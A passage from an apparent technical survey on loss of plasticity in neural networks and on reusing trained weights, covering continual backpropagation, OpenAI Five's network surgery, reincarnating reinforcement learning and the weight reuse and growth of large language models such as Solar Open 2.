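1. Estimate how useful each hidden unit is, by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights and averaging over recent steps.
2. Set aside units that are too new to judge. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this meant units less than 1,000 updates old.
3. Replace a tiny fraction of the remaining units, starting with the least useful. Each replacement gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

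A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not affect the network's output until training changes them. At a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, a layer of 512 units replaces about one unit every 200 updates. On CIFAR-100, continual backpropagation eliminated the shortfall relative to networks trained from scratch, while shrink and perturb applied at every step only reduced it. On Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation did best, but shrink and perturb and a plain penalty on large weights also preserved plasticity. For the walking robot, continual backpropagation needed a slight weight penalty, because without one the results depended heavily on the hyperparameters.

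### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

"Loss of plasticity" can mean a loss of *trainability*, the ability to reduce error on new training data, or of *generalisability*, the ability to do well on unseen examples. The warm-started ResNets of Ash and Adams lost some generalisability but no trainability.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, tested whether methods that preserve trainability also preserve generalisation. They trained networks on 10% of a data set with half the labels replaced by random ones, and then on the complete set with correct labels. The networks fitted the complete set almost perfectly but did worse on test images than fresh networks. Four methods designed to preserve trainability sped up the fitting, but none improved test accuracy. One of them, ReDo, reinitialises inactive units, much as continual backpropagation does. Weight penalties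 and data augmentation did improve test accuracy, and the largest improvement came from a version of shrink and perturb that moved each weight 80% of the way back to its original random value.

Continual backpropagation raised test accuracy in the 20-round CIFAR-100 experiment, which seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results, but the length of training may explain the difference. Many units had become inactive after 20 rounds, so replacing them helped. Lee and colleagues found that modern networks could still fit their data after a single warm start, which left such methods little to repair. They also found that neither weight size nor the share of active units consistently predicted test accuracy. A developer can distinguish a lost ability to fit the training data from poorer generalization by training a fresh network for comparison. If the warm-started network fits the training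 data equally well but scores lower on the test set, replacing inactive units is unlikely to be enough.

Resetting weights can erase knowledge that the developer no longer has the data to restore. Lee and colleagues therefore train two copies of the network. The "Hare" learns in the usual way. After every step, the "Tortoise" moves 0.1% of the way towards the Hare's weights, so it changes slowly and averages out short-lived fluctuations. Every ten passes through the data, the Hare restarts from the Tortoise's weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method beat even networks trained from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, where warm starts did the most damage, shrink and perturb worked better.

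### Whether large language models lose plasticity

Post-training a language model is a warm start, so any loss of plasticity during pretraining could weaken the final model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights and published checkpoints from several stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). After training to follow instructions, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

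Part of this decline is due to forgetting. Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models and found that the same amount did more damage to models pretrained for longer. Post-training also changes the weights, so it may destroy more of what a heavily pretrained model knows. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in 7-billion-weight models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

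Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured the ability to learn more directly. They trained eight models, ranging from 5 million to 314 million weights, on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy. At first, training on the other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn for most of the larger models, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest declined after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights did not decline until after the seventh.

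A formula fitted to these results predicts when the decline starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, excluding the vocabulary table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. The formula puts the decline at a T of about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights, and at about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Both predictions agree with the OLMo results, although they extrapolate well beyond the largest model tested. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8.

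Some commercial models have probably passed this point. The formula gives a threshold of roughly 10 trillion tokens for 8 billion weights, and Springer and colleagues put the pretraining of Llama-3-8B at 15 trillion. Meta still turned that model into a working assistant, so the early harm from passing the threshold is probably small. The measured effects were also small, with the largest model's score on Vietnamese improving by a little over 1.5% before it began to worsen. But a developer who starts each new model from the last one's weights, as the makers of Solar Open 2 did, adds to the same token total with every generation.

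Andrew Lampinen argues in his essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that the field has focused on the wrong problems. He points out that developers take language models through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on very different data, which would not work if the models suffered severe forgetting or loss of plasticity. He credits the models' size, broad pretraining and standard techniques such as normalisation (which keeps the values inside a network within a stable range) with reducing these problems, though not eliminating them. The success of these pipelines rules out a collapse like the walking robot's, but it is weaker evidence against a performance drop of a few percent, which a developer would notice only by comparing checkpoints.

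Some of the laboratory results may also reflect unrealistically sudden changes of task. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) blended each task into the next and found that networks kept their plasticity much longer. But sudden changes cannot be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of their smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these declined too. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first measurement, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time.

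*Weight decay*, an ordinary hyperparameter, may considerably reduce the loss of plasticity. It pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, like a continuous version of the shrinking in shrink and perturb. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Models with more than the usual setting of 0.1 did better after fine-tuning. In a model pretrained for seven times the usual number of tokens, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining error, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. A team that tunes its base model only for pretraining error could therefore choose a setting that makes the fine-tuned model worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used 0.1 throughout, so stronger weight decay might have delayed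 the decline they measured.

Richard Sutton, who co-authored the continual backpropagation work, thinks these problems can be solved. He told Amii that other researchers may find better methods, but that continual backpropagation at least shows that a solution to loss of plasticity exists. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his Oak Lab co-founder Khurram Javed, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the same ideas. The 2024 experiments do not test that claim, because they measured how well networks learned current data, and the CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old classes. They also do not settle whether continual backpropagation would help language models. Hernandez-Garcia, who worked on both papers, lists it among the possible remedies for those models, but he and his colleagues did not try it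 on theirs.

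## Ten months of training through changing code: OpenAI Five

The networks in the warm-start experiments kept the same design while their data grew. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2, and its developers kept the weights but changed almost everything else, including the inputs, the network's size, the training code and the rules of the game.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that made about 20,000 decisions per game. For each decision, it received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Most of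 the network's 159 million weights belonged to an LSTM, a layer that carries its state from one step to the next and so can remember earlier events. The training algorithm was PPO, as for the walking robot. The agent played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

The run began in June 2018. In April 2019 the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though that count includes games the human players abandoned. The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

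### Why the system kept changing

Berner and colleagues give three reasons for the changes:

- The developers revised the training process and the network's architecture as they learned what worked.
- They started with a simplified game and added its mechanics piece by piece, as engineers usually do with a complex system.
- Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions with different rules, heroes and maps. The agent had to play the latest version to face human players.

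The code changed roughly every two weeks. Training a new agent from scratch each time would have been safer, but training to a high level took months and a great deal of money. The agent received the last game update eight days before the match against OG, too late to start over.

### Surgery

The team's alternative was *surgery*, an offline edit that converts the old network into one that fits the changed system and plays as well as before. Training stops, a program computes the new weights from the old ones, and training resumes. If the game, the inputs and the possible actions have not changed, the new network should compute exactly the same function as the old one:

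π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Here π is the old network's *policy*, which turns an observation into a probability for each action, and π̂ is the new network's policy. The two networks can have different numbers of weights.

When the developers add inputs, the two networks no longer receive the same observation, so the condition has to refer to the state of the game, s. If E is the old code that turns this state into inputs and Ê is the new code, the requirement becomes:

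π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s

Most of the edits changed the inputs. In October 2018, for example, the developers added timers showing when certain monsters and power-ups would next appear. Surgery connects a new input to the network with weights of zero.

An invented unit with two inputs, a hero's health and the distance to an enemy, shows the effect. The inputs are currently 0.6 and 0.5, and their weights are 2 and −1, so the unit's sum is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The developers then add a third input, a timer that currently reads 0.8.

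| Weights | Health (0.6) | Distance (0.5) | Timer (0.8) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | −1 | none | 0.7 |
| Timer added with a random weight | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Timer added with a zero weight | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The zero-weight version after one training step | 2.03 | −0.975 | 0.04 | 0.7625 |

The random weight changes the sum from 0.7 to 1.9 before the network has learned anything about timers. In a real network, this noise spreads to later layers, makes the agent play badly and causes large gradients that destroy learned behaviour. The zero weight leaves the sum unchanged, and training can still adjust that weight. The last row assumes a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss that falls by 0.5 for each unit the sum increases. The gradient for each weight is then −0.5 times its input, so the timer's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04.

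An input can also change position. A network identifies its inputs only by position, so if developers insert "armour" between "maximum health" and "attack damage", the network will apply its attack damage weights to armour unless those weights move too. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated this step in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*. Their tool names every input, traces which weights each one affects in the old and new networks, and compares the results. It then moves the weights of inputs that have only changed position and marks where new weights are needed. When the researchers added a group of 12 inputs per hero to the network that played OG, the tool could transfer 98.68% of the old weights, and tracing the connections took about 38 seconds. The tool can't follow single inputs beyond the first fully connected layer, which mixes them together, but it can still follow groups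 of inputs that the network processes separately.

To widen a layer, the developers gave each new unit random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, as continual backpropagation does with its replacement units. The incoming weights have to be random because units that start with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and remain copies of each other.

Sometimes the developers wanted a new part of the network to start as a copy of an existing one. In the months before the agent's first tournament, for example, they split an output that determined both where a hero moved and where it placed wards, items that reveal part of the map (OpenAI, 2018). The agent had often dropped wards in the direction it was walking. The two copies started with the same weights, and training could then adapt each to its own job.

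Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which don't fit a network with a new shape. When training restarted, the developers therefore set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours, so that these averages could settle before any weights changed. They also had to edit all the stored older versions that served as opponents. A flawed edit would have weakened those opponents permanently, because their weights no longer changed.

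### Net2Net and other edits that preserve a network's function

Surgery builds on *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015), a method developed for image classifiers. To widen a layer, Net2Net copies units with their incoming weights and divides the outgoing weights among the copies. If a unit with an outgoing weight of 6 is copied once, the unit and its copy each get an outgoing weight of 3, so the next layer receives the same total. A little random noise then lets the copies diverge. To deepen a network, Net2Net inserts a layer that passes its input on unchanged. This works with ReLU units, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, but not with some older kinds of unit.

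OpenAI's zero outgoing weights are closer to *network morphism*, a later method that sets either the incoming or the outgoing weights of new units to zero. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) compares both methods with a third, which adds units in identical pairs with opposite outgoing weights. The two units' contributions cancel at first, so no weight has to start at zero.

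Chen and colleagues tested widening on ImageNet. They trained a classifier with about 30% of the usual number of weights in most of its layers, widened it to full size and continued training. It reached the same final accuracy as a full-size network trained from scratch, after about 3 million batches instead of 5 million. The 3 million doesn't include training the small network, so the saving matters most to developers who already have one.

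The widened network reached full accuracy, while the warm-started networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments fell short. One difference is that the small ImageNet classifier had already trained on all the data, while the warm-started networks had begun with only half. OpenAI Five is more like the warm-started networks, because it first trained on a simpler game than the one it finally had to play.

### What surgery preserved only roughly

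On 26 August 2018 the developers enlarged the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which raised the network's total from 44 million weights to 157 million. The change could not preserve the agent's behavior exactly because an LSTM feeds its state back into itself. Random weights for the new units would have disturbed the old ones, and zeros would have left the new units identical to one another. The developers used small random weights, with the largest values that did not noticeably weaken the agent's play.

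No edit can preserve behaviour exactly when the rules or the available actions change. After some game updates, the old policy played well enough to adapt without help. New actions caused more trouble. A hand-written script had controlled Buyback, which revives a dead hero for a price, until the developers gave control to the network. At first the network used it worse than the script had. Because every team in the training games now misused it, the agent began adapting its whole strategy to such games and lost a lot of skill. The developers then introduced changes of this kind gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly.

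Removing parts was mostly impossible, since the network might depend on them, so the developers often left outdated inputs in place and fixed them at constant values. One such input, from a brief experiment with "team spirit", which controls how much each hero's reward depends on the whole team's success, left behind 128 weights that had the same effect whatever happened in the game. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member found that setting all these weights to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the unmodified one. Changing them in other random directions always made the agent worse, and Berner and colleagues could not explain why setting them to zero helped.

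The team reports more than twenty successful surgeries and many unsuccessful attempts. The published list covers 15 dates, several with more than one change, and omits every edit the developers reversed after training failed.

### Rerun

The agent kept its skill through these edits and continued to improve. According to OpenAI (2019), the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost to professionals the previous August. These games used the newest rules, which favoured the newer agent.

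To find out how much surgery had saved, the developers then trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final code, network design and game version from the start.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random, June 2018 | Random, May 2019 |
| Code, network and game rules | Changed throughout the run | Final versions from the start |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 at the match against OG | 150 ± 5 |
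| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Both totals include only the computing that updated the weights, which was about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest was spent on playing the training games.

Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after each of twenty major surgeries, at two months a time, would have taken 40 months instead of 10. The two-month figure is uncertain because the dates they give for Rerun are inconsistent. The compute figures are more reliable and give a similar ratio. Twenty runs the size of Rerun would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times the total for OpenAI Five. Both calculations probably overstate the saving. Without surgery, the team would have made fewer changes, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge,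 and would not have needed to train every intermediate agent to championship level.

Rerun reached a higher level of skill with a fifth of the compute, but it depended on a code base and settings that the developers had worked out during the ten-month run. Some features matter only to strong players, and the team could test those only because it always had a strong agent available. The team also tested hyperparameters during the long run. In the days before the August 2018 tournament, the developers repeatedly changed the learning rate in the hope of a late improvement, a practice they later called "designing skyscrapers". Rerun's schedule was much simpler and adjusted only four hyperparameters. Much as in hyperparameter transfer, Rerun used the results of the earlier tuning but not the earlier weights.

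However, the final code did not contain everything the long run had learned from. OpenAI Five was already a strong player when it received the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops to the ground when its owner dies, in November 2018. When the developers repeated the training with all the final items available from the start, the agent's skill began to fall as it started to use the Rapier. When they banned the item from purchase, its skill kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the original agent avoided the problem because its heroes shared all their rewards by then, so an item passing between teammates disrupted the estimates of future reward less.

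Surgery therefore made the development possible, but the agent ended up weaker than a network trained from scratch could become. Rerun does not show how much of this difference came from surgery, because OpenAI Five had also trained under older game rules and gone through failed hyperparameter experiments.

### A test for lost plasticity

Loss of plasticity is another possible cause, but an agent can also stop improving because it never tries the actions it needs.

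Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, use an edit much like surgery to tell the two apart. They freeze the last layers of the network, h, and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised set of layers. One copy trains and the other stays frozen:

prediction = h(x) + h₁(x) − h₂(x)

At first the two copies cancel out, as in Painter's pairs of units, so the agent behaves exactly as before. The number of weights being trained also stays the same. If the agent then improves faster than an unedited copy of itself, the most likely explanation is that its old layers had lost the ability to learn.

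The researchers tested this on 57 Atari games, usually making the edit 50 million frames into a 200-million-frame run. In Phoenix, where the agent's score had stopped rising, the edit doubled the final score. In Assault, where the score had also stopped rising, the edit made no difference because the agent's problem was exploration. It had to start using an action that had not mattered earlier in the game. OpenAI retired its Dota agent four years before this test existed, and the cause of that agent's plateau remains unknown.

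### When the old weights do not fit

Surgery requires a place for the old weights in the new network, so it cannot, for example, turn a network without memory into an LSTM. Another OpenAI project ran into this limit while training a robot hand for months in simulation. Its developers copied the old network's behaviour instead, as described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The new network controlled the simulated hand, and training pushed its action probabilities and its estimates of future reward towards those of the old one. This distillation worked for any change of architecture as long as the possible actions stayed the same, and it produced the project's best policies.

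Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, propose making such reuse a normal part of research. They use *reincarnating* to mean any reuse of an earlier agent's weights, behaviour or data to train a later one. They focus on the case where the old agent supplies a policy and the new one is *value-based*, which simple copying handles badly. A value-based agent estimates a Q-value for each action, the total future reward it expects after taking that action, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

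Copying a policy teaches the new agent which actions to prefer, but not how much reward to expect. Q-values of 5 and 1 for two actions produce the same preferences as 105 and 101, but at most one of these pairs can predict the reward correctly. When the copying stops and the agent has to learn from its predictions alone, its performance can collapse. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this kind of inconsistency caused the collapses they saw in earlier methods.

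Their own method, *QDagger*, combines the two kinds of training in one loss:

L = L_TD + λ × L_distil

L_TD, the temporal-difference loss, compares each Q-value with the reward the agent actually received over the next few steps plus its estimate of what would follow. L_distil measures how far the student's action probabilities, calculated from its Q-values, differ from the teacher's. The weight λ sets how strongly the teacher influences the student. Training has three stages:

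1. The student trains with both parts of the loss on stored games that the teacher played.
2. The student plays for itself and trains on its own games. The teacher still indicates what it would have done in each situation, including situations that only the student's mistakes lead to.
3. λ falls to zero, which *weans* the student off the teacher. From then on, it learns only from rewards.

Weaning matters for a project that replaces its agent many times, because each new agent would otherwise depend on its predecessors indefinitely. It also lets the student surpass a mediocre teacher. In one comparison, a student that only imitated its teacher ended up about as good as the teacher. A student that also learned from rewards, with λ held constant, did somewhat better but soon levelled off. The student with a declining λ was still improving at the end.

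The main experiment used ten Atari games. The teacher was a standard agent trained for 400 million frames, which took a week on one graphics processor. The student used the same type of network but got only 10 million frames and a small sample of the teacher's stored games. Agarwal and colleagues scored random play as 0 and the teacher as 1. A student trained from scratch reached about 0.39, and one pretrained on the stored games without access to the live teacher reached roughly 0.5. Two other methods that imitated the teacher lost performance during weaning. Only QDagger exceeded the teacher's score within the 10 million frames, and it did so in 75% of runs.

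QDagger can also move an agent to a different architecture. The researchers transferred a small Atari agent to a deeper network with a better learning algorithm, and the new agent outperformed the original within 5 million frames. The same design trained from scratch needed an extra 50 million frames, or 48 hours on a graphics processor, to catch up.

When the architecture stays the same, ordinary warm starts can need even less training. Agarwal and colleagues took a published Atari agent, gave it a newer training algorithm and lowered its learning rate. After 20 million more frames, it matched an agent trained from scratch for 400 million.

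The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a simulated humanoid that had to learn to run, the reincarnated agent led for 10 million steps, then the agent trained from scratch caught up. In a simulator for steering high-altitude balloons by choosing among winds, a new agent with memory surpassed its teacher, but the teacher did better still when it was trained further. The teacher had spent 40 days training on a broader range of regions, and its weights probably held knowledge that the new agent could not learn by imitating it in the narrower simulator.

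A student's quality also depends on how its teacher behaves, not just how well it scores. In the Atari tests, two teachers with similar scores produced students of different quality. Agarwal and colleagues warn that reincarnation can pass on an old system's undesirable traits.

### Work since 2022

Formanek, Shock and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Reincarnation*, applied the idea to systems of several cooperating agents. They used a simulated two-legged runner with a separate agent for each of its six joints, and tested all 64 combinations of agents that could learn from old data. Some combinations did better than training from scratch and learned faster than a system in which every agent used old data, but others did considerably worse. When the researchers gave all six agents only the best of the earlier games, the system seemed to learn more slowly at first than one trained from scratch,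 and pulled ahead only after about 125,000 steps. Adding mediocre games helped from the beginning, perhaps because they were more like the agents' own early attempts.

Other researchers have made growth a planned part of training. *Growing with Experience* (2025) starts with a small policy network and enlarges it through network morphism, which allowed larger networks to solve tasks they had previously failed to learn. *GRAPE* (2026) uses a similar edit to expand image classifiers while training them to resist deliberately misleading inputs.

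Preserving the function exactly may not always be necessary. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) adds new layers to the critic, the network that estimates future reward, and finds that they can start with ordinary random weights. The critic does not choose actions directly, so briefly disturbing it may do less harm than disturbing a policy. The method also lowers the learning rate as the critic grows and periodically resets the critic to its original depth.

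The benefit of reusing an old agent on a new task remains hard to predict. In an experiment in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), agents began each new task by exploring with policies from earlier tasks instead of random actions. This improved forward transfer on average, but the size of the gain depended on the pair of tasks and the continual-learning method.

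## Starting a new language model from the previous generation: Solar Open 2

OpenAI Five's developers edited one network for ten months. Makers of large language models usually continue from old weights only within a generation, and pretrain the next generation from random weights. Google's releases follow this pattern. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro as the basis of Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash as the basis of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, also started from scratch, and later models in the family build on the first, according to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

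These entries are a sentence or two long and give no reasons. They also don't rule out partial reuse, since a new model could copy a few old weights without being a modification of the old model. Continuing from Gemini 3 Pro preserved some behaviour on average, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring within 0.33% of its predecessor in automated tests of safety, tone and unjustified refusals.

### What Solar Open 2 could reuse

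Developers probably start afresh for technical reasons. Old weights fit only a layer with the same shape and computation, and a new generation is usually larger and often has a different design. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Sunk Costs* that developers often discard smaller models and intermediate checkpoints because their size limits what they can do. For Solar Open 2, the South Korean company Upstage copied the weights that still fitted from Solar Open 1 and started the rest from random values (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

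Both Solar models have 48 layers and represent each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. An *embedding table* produces the first version of this list, and an output layer turns the last version into scores for the next token. Each layer in between has two main parts:

- *Attention* gathers information from earlier tokens. It computes a *query* for the current token, compares it with a *key* for each earlier token, and takes in more of an earlier token's *value* when the two match well.
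- A *mixture of experts* then processes the token. It contains many small networks, the experts, and a *router* that picks eight of them for each token. One additional shared expert processes every token.

Solar Open 2 has 250 billion weights and 320 routed experts per layer, up from 102 billion and 128 in Solar Open 1. Upstage also replaced 36 of the 48 attention layers with *linear attention*, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. This reduces the compute needed to process long texts, and the new model can take in a million tokens at once, up from about 131,000.

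| Part of Solar Open 2 | Weights (billions) | Starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table and output layer | 1.61 | Copied |
| Normalisation | Under 0.01 | Copied |
| 12 standard attention layers | 0.91 | Copied, except for a small new gate |
| 36 linear attention layers: query and output matrices | 2.42 | Copied from the old attention layers |
| 36 linear attention layers: key and value matrices, other new parts | About 2.5 | Random |
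| Shared experts | 0.75 | Copied |
| Routed experts and routers | About 241.7 | Random |

The copied weights come to 5.69 billion, or 2.3% of the new model. The embedding table and output layer could be copied because both models use the same 196,608-token vocabulary. The key and value matrices of the linear attention layers could not come from Solar Open 1, because its attention layers share 8 sets of keys and values among 64 sets of queries, while linear attention needs 64 sets of each. The copied queries in those layers therefore started out paired with random keys, so any match the old layers had learned between queries and keys was lost.

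Upstage discarded all of Solar Open 1's routed experts, which held roughly 97 billion of its 102 billion weights. Routed experts also hold nearly all the weights in Solar Open 2. The old model's 128 experts could not be matched one-to-one with the new model's 320, and Upstage was concerned that filling the gap with duplicates would leave the experts too similar to specialise.

### A faster start and an unknown finish

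Upstage measured the benefit by training a 200-billion-weight test model twice with the same architecture, data and training algorithm. The run that started with the 5.69 billion copied weights reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while the run that started with entirely random weights needed 21.5 billion. At a loss of 1.8, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 17%.

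The copied weights therefore saved 8.9 billion tokens in the early part of training. The full pretraining of Solar Open 2 used about 12 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. What the early lead is worth by the end depends on how it develops:

- If the random start always needed 1.7 times as many tokens, it would take about 20 trillion to match the actual run, and copying would have saved an enormous amount of computation.
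- If the lead stayed at 8.9 billion tokens, copying would have saved less than 0.1% of pretraining.

The ratio grew from about 1.15 at a loss of 2.6 to 1.7 at a loss of 1.8, and was still growing when the comparison stopped. But Upstage does not compare the two starts at the end of training, in either loss or benchmark scores.

Results from time-series forecasting suggest that the early advantage of reused weights may not last. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared pretrained language-model weights with random ones as a starting point for this task. After 128 training steps, one pretrained model had an error score of 20.1, while its randomly initialised counterpart scored 154.5. By step 4,096, the pretrained and randomly initialised models had similar errors. The warm-start gap on CIFAR-10 shows that reused weights can even lead to a worse final model, but this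 is less of a concern for Solar Open 2 because almost 98% of its weights were new.

The finished model's scores cannot settle the question either, because Solar Open 2 was also larger than Solar Open 1, with a different architecture, better data and much more training on agent tasks. It solved 70.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 15.4% for Solar Open 1.

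Redesigning the model probably saved more training than reusing its weights. Upstage trained two 10-billion-weight models from scratch, one with each architecture. The new architecture reached 0.55 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, after 210 billion tokens, while the old one needed 671 billion. These results are not directly comparable with the weight-copying test, which used a much larger model and a different measure. Still, a saving of this size helps explain why developers give up old weights for a better design. As far as Upstage knows, every other recent large model that mixes the two kinds of attention was pretrained from scratch.

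### Growing a model without redesigning it

Wang and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that is missing for Solar Open 2, but on a model that kept its basic design as it grew. They trained a 3-billion-weight mixture of experts, saved it at 12 points, doubled the number of layers in each saved copy, and gave all the enlarged models the same amount of further training. A 6-billion-weight model trained from scratch with this amount of training averaged 38.8% over several tests, compared with 42.1% for the model grown from the earliest copy and 49.0% for one grown from a copy saved near the end of the smaller model's training.

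This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the small model, which is reasonable for a developer who already has that model. When Wang and colleagues included it, most grown models did about as well as one trained from scratch, or slightly better. Those grown very late did worse because too little of the total computation remained for training at full size. The researchers therefore advise using at least roughly as much computation after growth as before it.

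They also found that the order of the copied layers matters. A developer can double a three-layer network by repeating the whole stack (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) or by repeating each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). In a well-trained language model, the average size of the weights rises gradually with depth. Repeating the stack puts an early layer right after a late one, and in the 3-billion-weight model this caused a drop in average weight size about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Repeating each layer in place avoided the drop and gave better results, once the small model had trained long enough to develop this gradual rise.

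To add experts, Wang and colleagues copied the old ones and added noise of about 1% of the weights' normal variation. Exact copies scored about one point lower on the tests, and giving the new experts random weights instead scored much lower. This suggests that Solar Open 2 might have benefited from keeping its old experts. However, Wang and colleagues also doubled the number of experts each token uses, while Upstage kept it at eight, so the same method might have left more of the copies idle.

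The largest experiment grew a model from 17 billion to 70 billion weights over a trillion tokens, doubling first its layers and then its experts. The resulting model scored 6.18 points higher than one trained from scratch with the same additional computation.

### From 2 billion to 120 billion weights

*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a more extreme case of growth, on single machines with eight graphics processors. Shravan started with a small model without experts and enlarged it three times, training it further after each enlargement.

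| Model | Stored weights (billions) | Weights used per token (billions) | Layers | Routed experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.78 | 1.78 | 8 | None |
| 5B | 4.96 | 2.24 | 8 | 20 |
| 9B | 9.36 | 3.92 | 20 | 20 |
| 120B | 118.67 | 5.93 | 20 | 460 |

Shravan's guiding principle was that parts of a network that have learned to work together should still fit together after each enlargement:

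1. *From 2B to 5B.* The old model had one ordinary network in each layer where the new one has experts. Shravan copied this network whole into a shared expert that processes every token, so the model could still do the old computation while the new router was learning. Each of the 20 routed experts received a random half of the old network's hidden units. The chance that all 20 miss a given unit is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.
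2. *From 5B to 9B.* The 20 new layers are copies of the old layers 1–8, then 1–4, then 1–8 again. The stack therefore still ends with layer 8, whose output the final scoring layer had learned to read.
3. *During the 9B stage.* Shravan removed the model's main signal for the position of each token, with the aim of handling longer texts. The loss rose by about 0.12 and soon recovered. This change came before the final phase of training at a low learning rate, while the weights could still adapt easily.
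4. *From 9B to 120B.* Each of the 20 experts became 23. In each copy, half of the hidden units received new random weights so that the copies would differ.

At the first step, an alternative method that transformed the old network mathematically to make the experts more diverse had a loss near 12. Random guessing among the model's 131,072 tokens gives 11.8, so almost nothing the old model had learned was still usable. The method Shravan chose had a loss of 5.0 to 5.8, compared with about 2.9 for the original 2B model. These figures come from notes made during the session because the saved results were lost.

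The evidence for the second step is weaker. In a short test, an arrangement ending in layer 4 had a slightly lower loss than the chosen one (3.66 against 3.74), but Shravan rejected it on principle. The chosen arrangement also repeats whole runs of layers, which Wang and colleagues found worse than repeating each layer in place.

The problem that concerned Upstage arose in the last step. In an early test with near-identical copies, the router could not tell the copies apart and kept choosing one from each group over the others. The number of unused experts rose from 27 to 168 out of 460 within a few hundred training steps. Choosing experts partly at random early in training kept all 460 in use. The released model started from the half-random copies, but its surviving logs also show that routing was concentrated on a few experts early on.

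At the 120B stage, Shravan kept the expert weights frozen in a compressed form and trained adapters on top of them, which reduced the memory needed for training. The final training loss was 1.78. Shravan reports losses instead of benchmark scores and did not train a 120B model from scratch, so the project is evidence that staged growth is possible on one machine, but it doesn't show that staged growth produces a better model.

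### A checkpoint that loaded without its weights

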